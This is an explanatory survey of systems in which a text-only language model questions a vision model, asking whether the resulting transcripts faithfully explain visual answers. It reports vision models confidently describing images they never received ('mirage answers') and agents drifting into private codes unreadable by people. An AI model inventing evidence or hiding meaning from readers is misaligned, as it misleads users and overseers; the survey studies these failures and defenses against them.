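# Question-and-answer transcripts between a language model and a vision model as explanations of visual answers

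## What the transcript is, and what it would have to show

Visual question answering is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) posed the task in an open-ended form and collected some 760,000 questions on about 250,000 images, such as how many slices of pizza there are, what a moustache is made of, and whether the person in the picture has 20/20 vision. They had in mind users such as visually impaired people, who often want one particular fact about a scene. Almost nine in ten of the answers are a single word.

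A short answer such as "two" doesn't show whether the model counted the objects in the image or repeated a common answer from its training data. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, point out that if "two" is the most frequent answer to "How many" questions in the training data, a model will often get such questions right without using the image. A conversation between two models is one possible record of how the answer was reached from the image.

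A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, one word or piece of a word at a time. A vision-language model also takes in an image. In the usual design, which Parcalabescu and Frank describe, a visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, and a language model processes those vectors together with the text of the question. Such a model can answer visual questions on its own, and none of its computation between image and answer has to be in words.

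The alternative is to split the job between two models. The *reasoner* is a language model that never receives the image, and the *observer* is a vision-language model that does. The observer writes a caption. The reasoner receives the caption and the user's question, sends the observer a follow-up question, receives the reply, and after a few rounds gives the final answer. The design includes follow-up questions because, as Agrawal and colleagues noted, generic captions are of little use when a question needs specific detail. The *transcript* is the caption plus all the questions and replies before the final answer. If all the reasoner's information about the image must come through the transcript, the design has a *text bottleneck*.

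Readability is only one reason to build such systems. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Be My Eyes*, wanted to let strong text-only models work on images without retraining them. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, wanted to prevent models from relying on shortcuts. In their opening example, a vision-language model was asked whether some men were assembling parts of a building and answered "yes" based on scaffolding and work clothes. Their own system, VISTA, asked about the men's actions and answered "no". Role names vary by paper; the observer is a "sensor" in VISTA, a "perceiver" in *Be My Eyes* and a "translator" in *SeeingEye* (2025).

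### Where the idea and the name came from

The idea is older than today's language models. Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two programs to play a guessing game. A-BOT had a picture. Q-BOT started with a one-sentence caption, such as two zebras walking around their pen at the zoo, and had to pick the picture out of a line-up. Q-BOT asked whether there were people in the shot or clouds in the sky, A-BOT replied, and after each round Q-BOT produced a numerical estimate of the image. Both programs earned a reward when the estimate moved closer to the actual image. The division of labour is the same as in the newer systems, although the task was to guess an image rather than answer a user's question about one.

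Das and colleagues gave two reasons for making the two programs exchange words instead of vectors. The first is that people can read the logs and even take over one of the roles. The second is that, with a vector channel, A-BOT could ignore every question and send the numerical description of the image directly. They called natural language an interpretable "bottleneck" between the programs.

The first of those reasons holds only while the words keep their ordinary meaning. In a toy version of the game, programs that started with meaningless symbols developed a private code, in which "X" was a request for the colour and "1" was the reply "red". Models that start from English and train together can develop a milder form of this problem, known as language drift. The choice of words over vectors is also unsettled. *Latent-Lens* (2026) compares sending a vision model's reply to a small language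 model as text with having the two models communicate through internal representations. *Free the Language Model From the Vision Encoder* (2026) keeps the text-only reader but replaces the conversation with a fixed program that writes out what the vision modules detect.

The name came from robotics. In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) had a language model plan a robot's actions. As the robot worked, they gave the model text reporting whether the last action had succeeded, describing the scene, and answering the model's questions. They compared this to a person's thoughts while unlocking a door, when one key does not fit and the person tries another. In their experiments, people rather than a vision model answered the language model's questions.

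Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the name "inner monologue" to the two-model arrangement in *Tackling Vision Language Tasks Through Learning Inner Monologues*. They presented their system, called IMMO, at the AAAI conference in 2024. In one of their printed examples, the user asks what a cat on a bench is doing. The reasoner asks whether the cat is lying down or standing up (lying down), then how its eyes are positioned (closed), and answers "sleeping". Yang and colleagues call the procedure "transparent and human-readable", and the example is at least human-readable.

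The term "inner monologue" implies more than that, so "transcript" fits better. Yang and colleagues take "inner monologue" from psychology, where it means silent verbal communication with oneself, but in their system two separate models exchange messages, and the text doesn't show what happens inside either one. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) also uses the term for the step-by-step text of a single vision-language model.

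### Faithful and merely convincing explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that people often confuse. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's real reasoning.

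A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting random content words in the input when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it, because the nicer-looking explanations would go with the right answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. They also rule out asking people to rate faithfulness, because someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation.

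One kind of explanation to compare with the transcript is the *post-hoc rationale*, which a system generates after it has fixed the answer. The model in *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) is a clear example. It first predicts an answer, then writes a justification from the image, the question and that answer. *Attentive Explanations* (2016), an earlier version of the work, reports that the model need not attend to the same evidence when it justifies an answer as when it predicts one.

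A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that a single model writes before its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as now a standard prompting technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) described it as an "interpretable window" on how the model might have reached its answer, but said that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

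Like a chain of thought, a transcript comes before the answer, and under a text bottleneck it is the reasoner's only source of information about the image. This is an advantage over a justification that a model composes afterwards. But the argument rests on the system's design, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn against taking such arguments at face value. Researchers had also considered attention mechanisms, the parts of a network that weight some inputs over others, "inherently interpretable" until later work cast doubt on whether the weights were faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, so they propose judging faithfulness by degree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both their distinction and their view that faithfulness is a matter of degree.

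### Four questions about a shop front

Whether the transcript is a good explanation is too broad a question to test. It includes at least four narrower questions, which are easier to tell apart with a small invented example.

The photograph shows a shop front, and the user asks, "Is the shop open?" The observer's caption is "A small bakery with a glass door and a striped awning." The reasoner asks, "Is there a sign on the door?" and the observer replies, "Yes, it reads OPEN." The reasoner then asks, "Are the lights on inside?" and the observer replies, "Yes." Finally, the reasoner asks, "Is anyone inside?" and the observer replies, "Yes, one person is standing behind the counter." The reasoner's final answer is "Yes, the shop is open."

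Here are the four questions, each with one way in which this transcript could fail it.

1. *Truth: are its statements true of the image?* Suppose the sign in the photograph reads CLOSED. The baker is inside, cleaning up. The observer got the sign wrong and the answer is wrong with it.
2. *Completeness: does it contain all the visual information the reasoner had?* Suppose the builders relaxed the design and gave the reasoner the photograph as well. The image shows a customer coming out with a loaf, and that detail tipped the answer. No line of the transcript mentions a customer.
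3. *Use: did the final answer depend on it?* Suppose the reasoner answers "yes" to this question whatever the observer replies, because "yes" was the usual answer to such questions in its training data. Change OPEN to CLOSED in the first reply, turn the lights off in the second, empty the shop in the third, and the answer is still "yes".
4. *Origin: does it show how each model arrived at its own lines?* Suppose the sign does read OPEN, but the letters are too small for the observer to make out. It produced "OPEN" because that is what signs on shop doors usually read. The reply is true by luck.

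The transcript's wording is identical in all four cases, so reading it closely cannot tell them apart, and each case requires a different kind of evidence. Checking truth requires the photograph. Checking completeness requires knowing how the builders connected the two models and what each one received. Checking use requires an *intervention test*, which means changing part of the explanation and measuring whether the final answer changes. Origin is the hardest to check because it concerns what happened inside each model, and an outsider can usually only vary the image or the question and observe the replies.

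This is also why a yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. Every line of a transcript can be true without affecting the answer, as when the reasoner would have answered "yes" anyway. A false reply can also determine the answer. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the user asks which country a map highlights, the observer wrongly replies "Nauru", and the reasoner answers "Nauru" instead of the Marshall Islands. They attribute the error to the observer's reply. That seems right, but only a rerun with a different reply would prove it.

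Completeness and use come apart as well. A text bottleneck guarantees that the transcript holds whatever the reasoner learned about this image, and guarantees nothing about whether the reasoner relied on it. In the other direction, an answer may depend heavily on the transcript and also on something outside it. *Be My Eyes* is built in a way that allows this. The text-only reasoner learns about the image only from the perceiver's messages, but at the end of the discussion the perceiver gives the final answer, and the perceiver has the image. (Completeness in this sense is about the reasoner, or whichever model answers, and not about the photograph. A transcript can hold everything the reasoner had and still leave out most of what is in the picture.)

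A correct final answer does not settle any of the four. Ye and colleagues describe an image for which their sensor repeatedly answered "two" when asked how many people there were, because it counted sculptures as people. The reasoner asked what was in the image and how many sculptures there were, and overrode the count because the replies were inconsistent. The final answer was right even though the transcript repeated a false statement. Yang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one of the observer's two replies about a food-web diagram is wrong but the reasoner still picks the right animal. They credit the reasoner with compensating for the error. It may have, but the user had offered only two animals to choose from, so a random guess would be right half the time.

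Truth differs from the other three because it is not part of faithfulness. If the observer misreads the bakery's sign and the reasoner relies on the misreading, a transcript that includes the misreading is an accurate record of a mistake, which is what someone looking for the fault would want. Jacovi and Goldberg insist more generally that an explanation method has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. But a reader who only wants to know whether the bakery is open needs the line about the sign to be true.

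Recording more text does little to show the origin of a question or reply. VISTA's reasoner writes a chain of thought before each query, so its log includes stated reasons for asking about the sculptures. Those reasons are more text from the same model, and the log doesn't show how the model arrived at them. For the sensor, the log has only the reply "two", without any reasons. The explanation that the sensor mistook sculptures for people comes from Ye and colleagues, who could look at the picture.

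## How the conversation runs, and which model sees what

What a transcript can show depends on what each model receives at each step. Yang and colleagues set this out for IMMO in five short equations. Their reasoner is Vicuna-7B, a small language model, and their observer is BLIP-2, a vision-language model. Write $T_i$ for the transcript after $i$ turns, and let the "problem" be the user's question with any answer options. In slightly simplified notation, the loop is:

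$$
\begin{aligned}
T_0 &= \text{Observer}(\text{image}) \\
Q_i &= \text{Reasoner}(\text{problem},\ T_{i-1}) \\
A_i &= \text{Observer}(\text{image},\ Q_i) \\
T_i &= T_{i-1} + Q_i + A_i \\
\text{answer} &= \text{Reasoner}(\text{problem},\ T_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The plus signs mean that the program appends text to the end of the record, and $t$ is the number of the last turn.

For the photograph of the bakery, $T_0$ is the caption about the glass door and the striped awning. The reasoner receives that caption with the user's question, "Is the shop open?", and generates $Q_1$, "Is there a sign on the door?" The observer receives the photograph and $Q_1$, and answers that the sign reads OPEN. On the next turn, the observer receives only the photograph and "Are the lights on inside?" Its input doesn't include the user's question or the earlier answer about the sign, because only the reasoner receives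 the whole exchange.

The builders choose the number of turns, $t$, in advance. Yang and colleagues describe the reasoner as deciding whether it has enough information, but their program runs $t$ turns and then prompts for the answer. They leave it to future work to let the reasoner decide when to stop. They credit the reasoner with "vigilance" for asking a second question to check a first reply that was already enough. The reasoner chose to use that question as a check, but the program would have made it ask a second question anyway. When they varied $t$ from 0 to 5, accuracy rose until two turns and then levelled off. Without training, accuracy dropped quickly after two turns, which they attribute to less relevant questions and wrong replies.

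Yang and colleagues tested IMMO on ScienceQA, a set of about 21,000 school science questions. With sixteen worked examples in the prompt and no training, IMMO answered 74.0% correctly, against 68.6% for the same language model with chain-of-thought prompting. After training it reached 84.8%, against 78.3% for a fine-tuned version of the language model. These results come from small 2023 models and are now of historical interest. The untrained comparison is cleaner because both systems had BLIP-2's captions and the same language model. In the trained comparison, IMMO had both the conversation and a stage of reinforcement learning that the baseline lacked. Only 48.7% of the questions come with an image, and the paper gives a single accuracy for each method, so it is unclear how much of either gain came from learning more about the pictures.

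None of these numbers measures whether the transcript explains the answer. In a table comparing IMMO with three other systems, Yang and colleagues mark IMMO and two other modular systems as "Interpretable". They mark LLaVA, a single vision-language model that scored higher (90.9%), as not interpretable. These marks reflect the modular design, which lets people read what each module wrote. They report no test of whether readers could use the text or whether the answer depended on it.

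### What the text bottleneck guarantees

The best argument for the transcript comes from the wiring. In IMMO the reasoner never receives the image, so the image can affect the final answer only by affecting the transcript. Information theory gives this a precise form:

$$
I(\text{image};\text{answer}\mid\text{problem}) \;\le\; I(\text{image};\text{transcript}\mid\text{problem})
$$

Here $I$ stands for mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means "given the problem". This condition matters because a question can reveal part of the image. For example, anyone who reads "What colour is the dog?" can guess that there is a dog. The formula means that, beyond what the problem already reveals, the answer can't carry more information about the image than the transcript does.

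The proof splits the information that the transcript and the answer jointly carry about the image in two ways:

$$
\begin{aligned}
I(\text{image};\text{transcript},\text{answer}\mid\text{problem})
&= I(\text{image};\text{transcript}\mid\text{problem}) + I(\text{image};\text{answer}\mid\text{problem},\text{transcript}) \\
&= I(\text{image};\text{answer}\mid\text{problem}) + I(\text{image};\text{transcript}\mid\text{problem},\text{answer})
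\end{aligned}
$$

The term $I(\text{image};\text{answer}\mid\text{problem},\text{transcript})$ is zero, because the reasoner produces the answer from the problem and the transcript, plus random sampling that has nothing to do with the image. The term $I(\text{image};\text{transcript}\mid\text{problem},\text{answer})$ can't be negative, since mutual information never is. What remains is the inequality. (It is a case of what textbooks call the data-processing inequality.)

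The inequality doesn't show that the reasoner used the transcript. Suppose half the shops in a collection of shop-front photographs are open, and the observer replies only OPEN or CLOSED, always correctly. The transcript then carries one bit about the image, and so does the answer of a reasoner that follows the reply. If the reasoner instead answers "yes" every time, its answer carries no information about the image, and the inequality still holds.

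The inequality also doesn't show that the transcript is true. An observer that replied CLOSED for every open shop and OPEN for every closed one would still pass on one bit, and a reasoner that had learned to expect the reversal could recover the right answer. The words need not have their ordinary meaning either. If the observer mentioned the awning exactly when the shop was open, the caption alone would convey whether it was open, but a human reader would see only a remark about an awning. The private codes in Das and colleagues' toy game satisfy the inequality as easily as plain English does. Because mutual information is an average over many images, the inequality can't be used to judge any single transcript.

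A transcript can satisfy the bottleneck without containing any evidence. In the text-channel comparison in *Latent-Lens*, the vision model receives the user's question with an instruction to answer in a single word or short phrase. The small language model then receives the question and that reply, and gives the final answer. Everything it learns about the image comes through text, but that text is only the vision model's answer. When the two models exchange internal representations instead, the small model's written prompt contains only the question, as it does when the model has no access to the image. A log of its written input would be the same in both cases, although the image could affect the answer in only one of them.

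Ye and colleagues bound how much information can pass through such a channel. If each of the sensor's replies comes from a finite list of $k$ possibilities, including a refusal, then $T$ replies carry at most $T \log k$ bits. VISTA allows at most 24 steps, so if the only possible replies were "yes", "no" and a refusal, the limit would be $24 \times \log_2 3$, or about 38 bits. That is far less information than a photograph contains, but picking one of four options takes only two bits, so the replies could still convey the answer itself.

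They also use this budget, which they call $C_T$, to argue that a narrow channel limits overfitting. Their theorem bounds the expected gap between a reasoner's error on its training examples and its error on new ones by $\sqrt{2C_T}$. This bound is too loose to support the argument, so the case for a narrow channel depends on experiments. They measure error on a scale from 0 to 1, so the gap can't exceed 1, but a single reply with only two possible values already makes the bound about 1.18.

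### How much the observer knows

Designs with the same bottleneck differ a good deal in what the observer receives. In *ChatGPT Asks, BLIP-2 Answers*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) built ChatCaptioner, which writes detailed captions rather than answering a user's question. The program always opens with "Describe the image in detail". ChatGPT then writes nine more questions and a summary. BLIP-2, the observer, receives the whole chat log with each new question.

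Giving the observer a log of the conversation makes follow-up questions easier to phrase, because the observer can tell what "it" refers to. It also makes agreement between replies less informative, because the observer can repeat an earlier reply from the log. IMMO's observer answers each question without seeing its earlier replies, so it can't copy them, though it may still misread the same sign in the same way each time.

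In ChatCaptioner, ChatGPT sometimes invented an answer to its own question, and BLIP-2 sometimes added a question after its reply. The program deleted this text from the log and didn't send it to either model on later turns, so the log is still a complete record of what the models read.

*IdealGPT* (You, Sun and colleagues, 2023) divides the language model's job into two roles, both filled by ChatGPT. A questioner reads the main question and a caption, and writes several sub-questions at once. The observer uses the image to answer each one separately. A reasoner then reads the caption and all the questions and answers, and writes an analysis and an answer to the main question. The paper's example breaks the question "What are the man and woman doing here?" into how the two are dressed, what they are doing and where they are. The conclusion is that they are about to get married.

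You and colleagues say that such a record makes it "straightforward to pinpoint" the reply or reasoning step behind a wrong result. Someone who has the picture can find a false reply, but only a rerun would show that the reply caused the error. The same is true of the map that IMMO's observer misread as Nauru.

An observer that isn't given the main question seems less able to include the answer in its replies. But IMMO's equations allow the reasoner to send the observer the user's question unchanged. If the reasoner sends "Is the shop open?" and the observer replies "Yes", the transcript contains the answer but no evidence for it.

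VISTA has a rule against this. Its sensor receives only the image and the current query, and its instructions limit it to six kinds of question: whether something exists, its basic properties, its location, simple activities, the content of text or symbols, and counts. It may also give one short overview of the scene. It replies "I cannot answer this question" to anything else, and the reasoner has to ask something simpler. Human annotators who checked 100 exchanges would have refused 14% of the queries that the sensor let through.

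Ye and colleagues also ran VISTA without the refusals. The trained system's accuracy fell from 53.79% to 51.37% on SpuriVerse, a test built around misleading visual cues, and rose from 76.40% to 77.33% on questions about everyday scenes. So the refusals seem to help when visual cues are misleading and to reduce accuracy on everyday scenes, though both differences are small.

VisualNoiseQA, a benchmark of 1,000 questions from October 2026, lets the language model forward the question to the vision model, but this is a poor strategy because the questions are ones a vision-language model usually gets wrong. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) put each candidate question to such a model eleven times and kept it only if the model chose the right option between one and five times. They also required that at least one person had solved it from the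 model's text replies, without seeing the image. For each query, the program draws five replies from the vision model, passes on one at random, and reports how many of the five agree with it.

The opening example asks where a woman is standing in relation to a man. The observer replies that she is behind him, and three of the five samples agree. But the observer also describes the two as walking arm in arm. A good reasoner notices that these descriptions conflict and concludes that the two are side by side. The transcript is useful here because it contains enough separate observations for one to be evidence against another.

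People in the reasoner's position answered between 69% and 92% of the sampled questions correctly, depending on the subject and the observer. No language model scored above 67.7% in any category. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the benchmark includes only questions that someone had already solved this way. Even so, people could work out many answers using only text from an unreliable observer.

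Nguyen and colleagues also sorted the queries by type. People opened with a broad request for a description 97% of the time. Qwen3.5-122B, the stronger of the two language models in the comparison, did so 75% of the time, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did so 38% of the time. In later rounds, 23% of the small model's queries were requests to confirm a guess, such as "So the answer is (B)?", compared with 13% of people's. The design withholds the main question from the observer, but such a query reveals the reasoner's tentative answer, so the observer's "yes" is weak evidence.

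Some designs give the main question to a component outside the conversation. *Grounded Multi-modal Conversation for Zero-shot Visual Question Answering*, by Zarei, Akkasi and Komeili, describes GMC-VQA, in which an object detector takes the user's question and selects the relevant regions of the image. The language model then holds a separate conversation about each region and one about the whole image. The observer sees one region and one question at a time. When the question is what someone is doing on their computer, the system crops the monitor, finds that the screen shows code, and answers "Programming". The final model's input contains the captions, questions and replies for each region, but no explanation of why the detector selected those regions.

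### Deciding when to stop

In RAPID (*Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning*, 2025), a multimodal model writes captions and a text-only model reasons from them without asking any questions. Among systems with follow-up questions, IMMO stops after a fixed count, and most later ones let the language model decide when to stop, within a limit.

In IdealGPT, the reasoner writes "We are not sure" when it lacks evidence. The program detects the phrase and starts another round, and the questioner receives the reasoner's analysis of what is missing, which can shape its next questions. In the last round, the reasoner writes the analysis in the same output as the answer, and no later step uses the analysis.

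Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Context Degradation in Large Multimodal Models*, use the same reasoner and observer that IMMO's equations describe. Their design, called DRP, also has the reasoner check after each reply whether the record is sufficient and then choose either QUERY or ANSWER. In their experiments, the limit was two rounds of up to three questions each. They claim that DRP keeps the reasoning "faithfully anchored to visual evidence", but the reasoner may misjudge whether the record is sufficient.

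Nguyen and colleagues replayed 2,000 conversations and prompted the two language models at each step to estimate the probability of each answer option. On everyday scenes, Qwen2.5-7B was already more than 70% confident after the first piece of evidence in 46% of its conversations, against 13% for the larger model. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence in its final answers was slightly higher when they were wrong (0.93 on average) than when they were right (0.89). Nguyen and colleagues caution that these self-reports may not match the models' internal states. The results are still a reason not to treat the end of a transcript as a sign that the evidence was sufficient.

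### Which model gives the answer

The vision model in *SeeingEye* knows the user's question from the start. It keeps revising one structured record, using tools such as text recognition and cropping, rather than adding replies to a log. In one example, the question is about an animal on a poster. The first record describes a church building but doesn't identify the animal. The vision model then divides the image into a grid, zooms in on the poster, and adds that the poster shows a person holding a dove.

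The reasoner reads the latest record with the question and the answer options. If it is confident enough, it answers. Otherwise it can request more detail, for at most three rounds, before it has to answer. The text bottleneck holds because the reasoner gives the final answer and never receives the image. But a vision model that has the question can work out the answer itself and write its conclusion into the record as if it were an observation. A reader who has only the final version of the record also can't see which statements the vision model revised.

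*Be My Eyes*, by Huang and colleagues, gives the observer even more information. Only the observer, called the perceiver, starts with the image, the question and the options. It is instructed to state all the text to the reasoner and describe the image in detail. The two models then exchange messages for up to five turns, and the perceiver writes the final answer.

That last step breaks the inequality because the perceiver still has the image when it answers. $I(\text{image};\text{answer}\mid\text{problem},\text{transcript})$ no longer has to be zero, and a detail that neither model mentioned can change the answer. Huang and colleagues also tested a one-turn version in which the perceiver sends a single description and the reasoner answers. The bottleneck holds in that version, and accuracy was 0.6 to 1.8 points lower on four benchmarks, so enforcing the bottleneck may reduce this system's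 accuracy only slightly.

*Keep the Image in Mind* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026; not the team behind ChatCaptioner) deliberately removes the bottleneck. One vision-language model, the solver, has access to the image throughout and gives the answer. It also maintains a written "Visual Board" with separate fields for image facts, uncertain image facts and reasoning steps. A text-only critic receives the board, the question and the proposed answer, and can prompt the solver to re-examine the image, but never answers the question itself. Another model can therefore check the board, but the board isn't the only route from the image to the answer.

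The table uses "observer" and "reasoner" for the two main roles unless a system needs other names.

| System | Who sees the image | Who sees the main question | Who sees the earlier exchange | Who gives the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatCaptioner | Observer | No main question | Both | Reasoner, as a caption |
| IdealGPT | Observer | Questioner and reasoner | Questioner and reasoner | Reasoner |
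| IMMO | Observer | Reasoner | Reasoner | Reasoner |
| GMC-VQA | Object detector; observer, one region at a time | Object detector and language model | Language model | Language model |
| DRP | Observer | Reasoner | Reasoner | Reasoner |
| *SeeingEye* | Observer | Both | Both, as the latest record | Reasoner |
| *Be My Eyes* | Observer | Observer, which states it to the reasoner | Both | Observer |
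| VISTA | Observer | Reasoner | Reasoner | Reasoner |
| VisualNoiseQA | Observer | Reasoner | Reasoner, with agreement counts | Reasoner |
| Visual Board | Solver | Solver and critic | Both, mainly as the latest board | Solver |

Zhu and colleagues keep the image available because a text-only reasoner can't check a wrong description against the picture. They compared the Visual Board with ProReason, an earlier system in which a text-only model answers from accumulated descriptions. On 500 geometry questions with the same pair of models, ProReason scored 51.60% and the Visual Board 58.75%. The vision-language model alone scored 51.40%, so ProReason gained almost nothing from separating the roles here. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of withholding the image, because the Visual Board also differs in its tools, its critic and the format of its record.

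The critic improved accuracy by 12.00 points with the smallest models tested and by 7.95 points with the next size up. With a stronger model, removing it raised accuracy slightly, from 68.47% to 69.80%. Its usefulness depends on finding a conflict in the text. In one printed example, the image facts describe a shape as a tetrahedron but the reasoning steps require an octahedron, so the critic requests another look. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss statements that are visually wrong but consistent with one another. If the bakery's sign read CLOSED but the board recorded an OPEN sign, lit windows and a person at the counter, a text-only critic would find no conflict.

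## When the vision model's replies are wrong or invented

A transcript records the vision model's replies but not how the model produced them. If one reply is that a bakery's sign reads OPEN, the transcript doesn't show whether that reply was based on the letters or was a guess. A reader without the photograph can judge the reply only by how reliable the model has been elsewhere and whether the reply fits with the others.

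Zhu and colleagues measured that reliability for ChatCaptioner in 2023. They showed human evaluators an image, the final caption, and all the questions and replies that led to it. The evaluators marked the wrong replies and judged whether the caption was correct. If it wasn't, they judged whether wrong replies were the cause. Four people assessed each image, and the images came from three collections of photographs, artworks and web pictures. On average, 66.7% of BLIP-2's replies and 81% of the captions were correct. The evaluators attributed 94% of the wrong captions to wrong replies.

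BLIP-2 is an old model, so the rates matter little now. The more interesting finding is that the captions were correct more often than the replies. At most 66.7% of the conversations were free of wrong replies, so at least 14% of the captions were judged correct despite a wrong reply in the log. One likely reason is that ChatGPT condensed ten replies into a few sentences and left some out. So a false reply in a transcript doesn't show that the result is false.

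The 94% figure is good evidence that a transcript helps people locate errors if they also have the image, as the evaluators did. But the evaluators' verdicts about causes were untested judgements, because nobody reran the conversations with corrected replies. This matters more for short answers such as "Yes, the shop is open" than for captions, because a reader can't tell which reply a short answer came from. A caption mostly restates the replies, so a reader can match a false statement to its source.

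### Replies with no image behind them

Vision-language models can misread a picture, and they also describe pictures they never received. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) named this second behaviour in *Mirage* and distinguished it from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to its description of a real input. A *mirage answer* describes visual evidence that the model never received, with no sign of doubt.

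The Phantom-0 test consists of 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates and floor plans. The models received the questions with no image and no further instructions. GPT-5 then checked each response for a mention of the missing image or any expression of uncertainty, and a response with neither counted as a mirage. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave mirage answers more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

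Ordinary instructions made this worse. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most gave mirage answers 90% to 100% of the time. Telling the models that the message had one attachment also raised the rates sharply. The program in a two-model system may well send its observer similar instructions.

If the photograph of the bakery fails to upload, the observer could still report the striped awning, the OPEN sign and the person behind the counter. The reasoner cannot detect that the image is missing because it never receives images. Asadi and colleagues warn about this kind of failure, in which a larger system drops an image and the model answers without it.

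Mirage answers are also often correct. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy when they received no images. Accuracy from the question alone is called a *blind baseline*. Chance explains some of it, since one of the six benchmarks contained only yes/no questions, half of which random guessing would get right, but it doesn't explain all of it. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level subjects, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions correctly (48%) without the pictures and scored 76% with them. Asadi and colleagues describe these questions as having four options each, so random guessing would give about 25%. A correct reply is therefore weak evidence that the observer used the image.

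GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that answers as if it has an image uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. They infer this from the scores and didn't examine the model's internal workings.

They also report that descriptions of missing images did not noticeably differ from descriptions of real ones. This is based on their own reading of the outputs, and a blinded test with other readers would be stronger evidence, but their printed examples support it. In one, GPT-5 interprets a nonexistent chest X-ray under the headings of a standard radiology report and reports nothing abnormal. Asking a vision model for more detail therefore does little to show that it has seen an image, because it can invent the detail too.

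### What the observer's internal states add

Phantom-0 withholds the image, but the observer in a working system normally has one. It is harder to tell whether a model has ignored an image it was given. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that a model had ignored its image in activations, the numbers a model computes between its input and output.

To get examples of both kinds of reply, they first ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if the two responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model responded, without the image, that it couldn't answer. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the label from the activations.

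A probe might succeed by picking up the topic or wording of a question. To reduce this risk, Ben-Levi and colleagues had another model paraphrase each question four times. For some questions, one wording led to a mirage-like response and another didn't, although the image and meaning were the same. With these matched pairs, simple linear probes on the model's main internal stream were right 57% to 75% of the time, where chance was 50%. A classifier that read only the text of the responses was right 45% to 67% of the time. The probes' advantage was clear for the larger of the two models on radiology questions (72% against 59%) but almost disappeared for the smaller one on a test of medical expertise (68% against 67%).

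So the activations contain a little information about how a reply arose that its text lacks. Another kind of probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, scored much higher, at 71% to 97%. Those scores are less surprising because the labels also came from comparing the runs with and without the image.

Another weakness is that the procedure can mislabel replies. If an observer reads OPEN correctly from the photograph but would also have guessed OPEN without it, the procedure labels the reply mirage-like even though the observer used the photograph. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and their findings correlational. They hypothesize that some mirages come from a false picture in the model's internal representations and others from habits of language alone. A saved transcript contains no activations, so only someone who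 can run the observer and inspect its internals can obtain this evidence.

### Training an observer to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way vision-language models learn. In standard training, a model pays a penalty, called the loss, when it gives the correct answer a low probability. Let $L_{\text{with image}}$ be the lowest average loss that any model can reach, and $L_{\text{without image}}$ the lowest that a model can reach while ignoring images. Then:

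$$
L_{\text{without image}} - L_{\text{with image}} = I(\text{answer};\text{image}\mid\text{question})
$$

The right-hand side is the information that the image adds once the question is known. It is small if the question makes the answer easy to predict. Suppose 95% of the door signs in the training photographs read OPEN, the rest read CLOSED, and the photograph always shows which. A model that never uses the photograph then has an extra loss of only about 0.29 bits per question. If half the signs read CLOSED, the extra loss would be one bit. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the loss never penalises a model for answering questions about them.

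Ahmed and colleagues therefore added such images. Their method first trains the component that passes visual information to the language model to tell the right image for a question from wrong ones. It then pairs each training question separately with its own image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's chest X-ray) and an image from an unrelated domain. The model learns to answer when it is given the question's own image and to decline otherwise.

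They trained ten different models in 15 runs. Before training, the models gave mirage answers to 45.0% to 88.2% of the test questions with blank or wrong images. After training, the range was 2.9% to 18.1%. The averages over four runs of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, show where the remaining errors were.

| Image shown with the question | Outcome measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
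| Blank | Mirage answer | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, unrelated domain | Mirage answer | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same kind | Mirage answer | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | False refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

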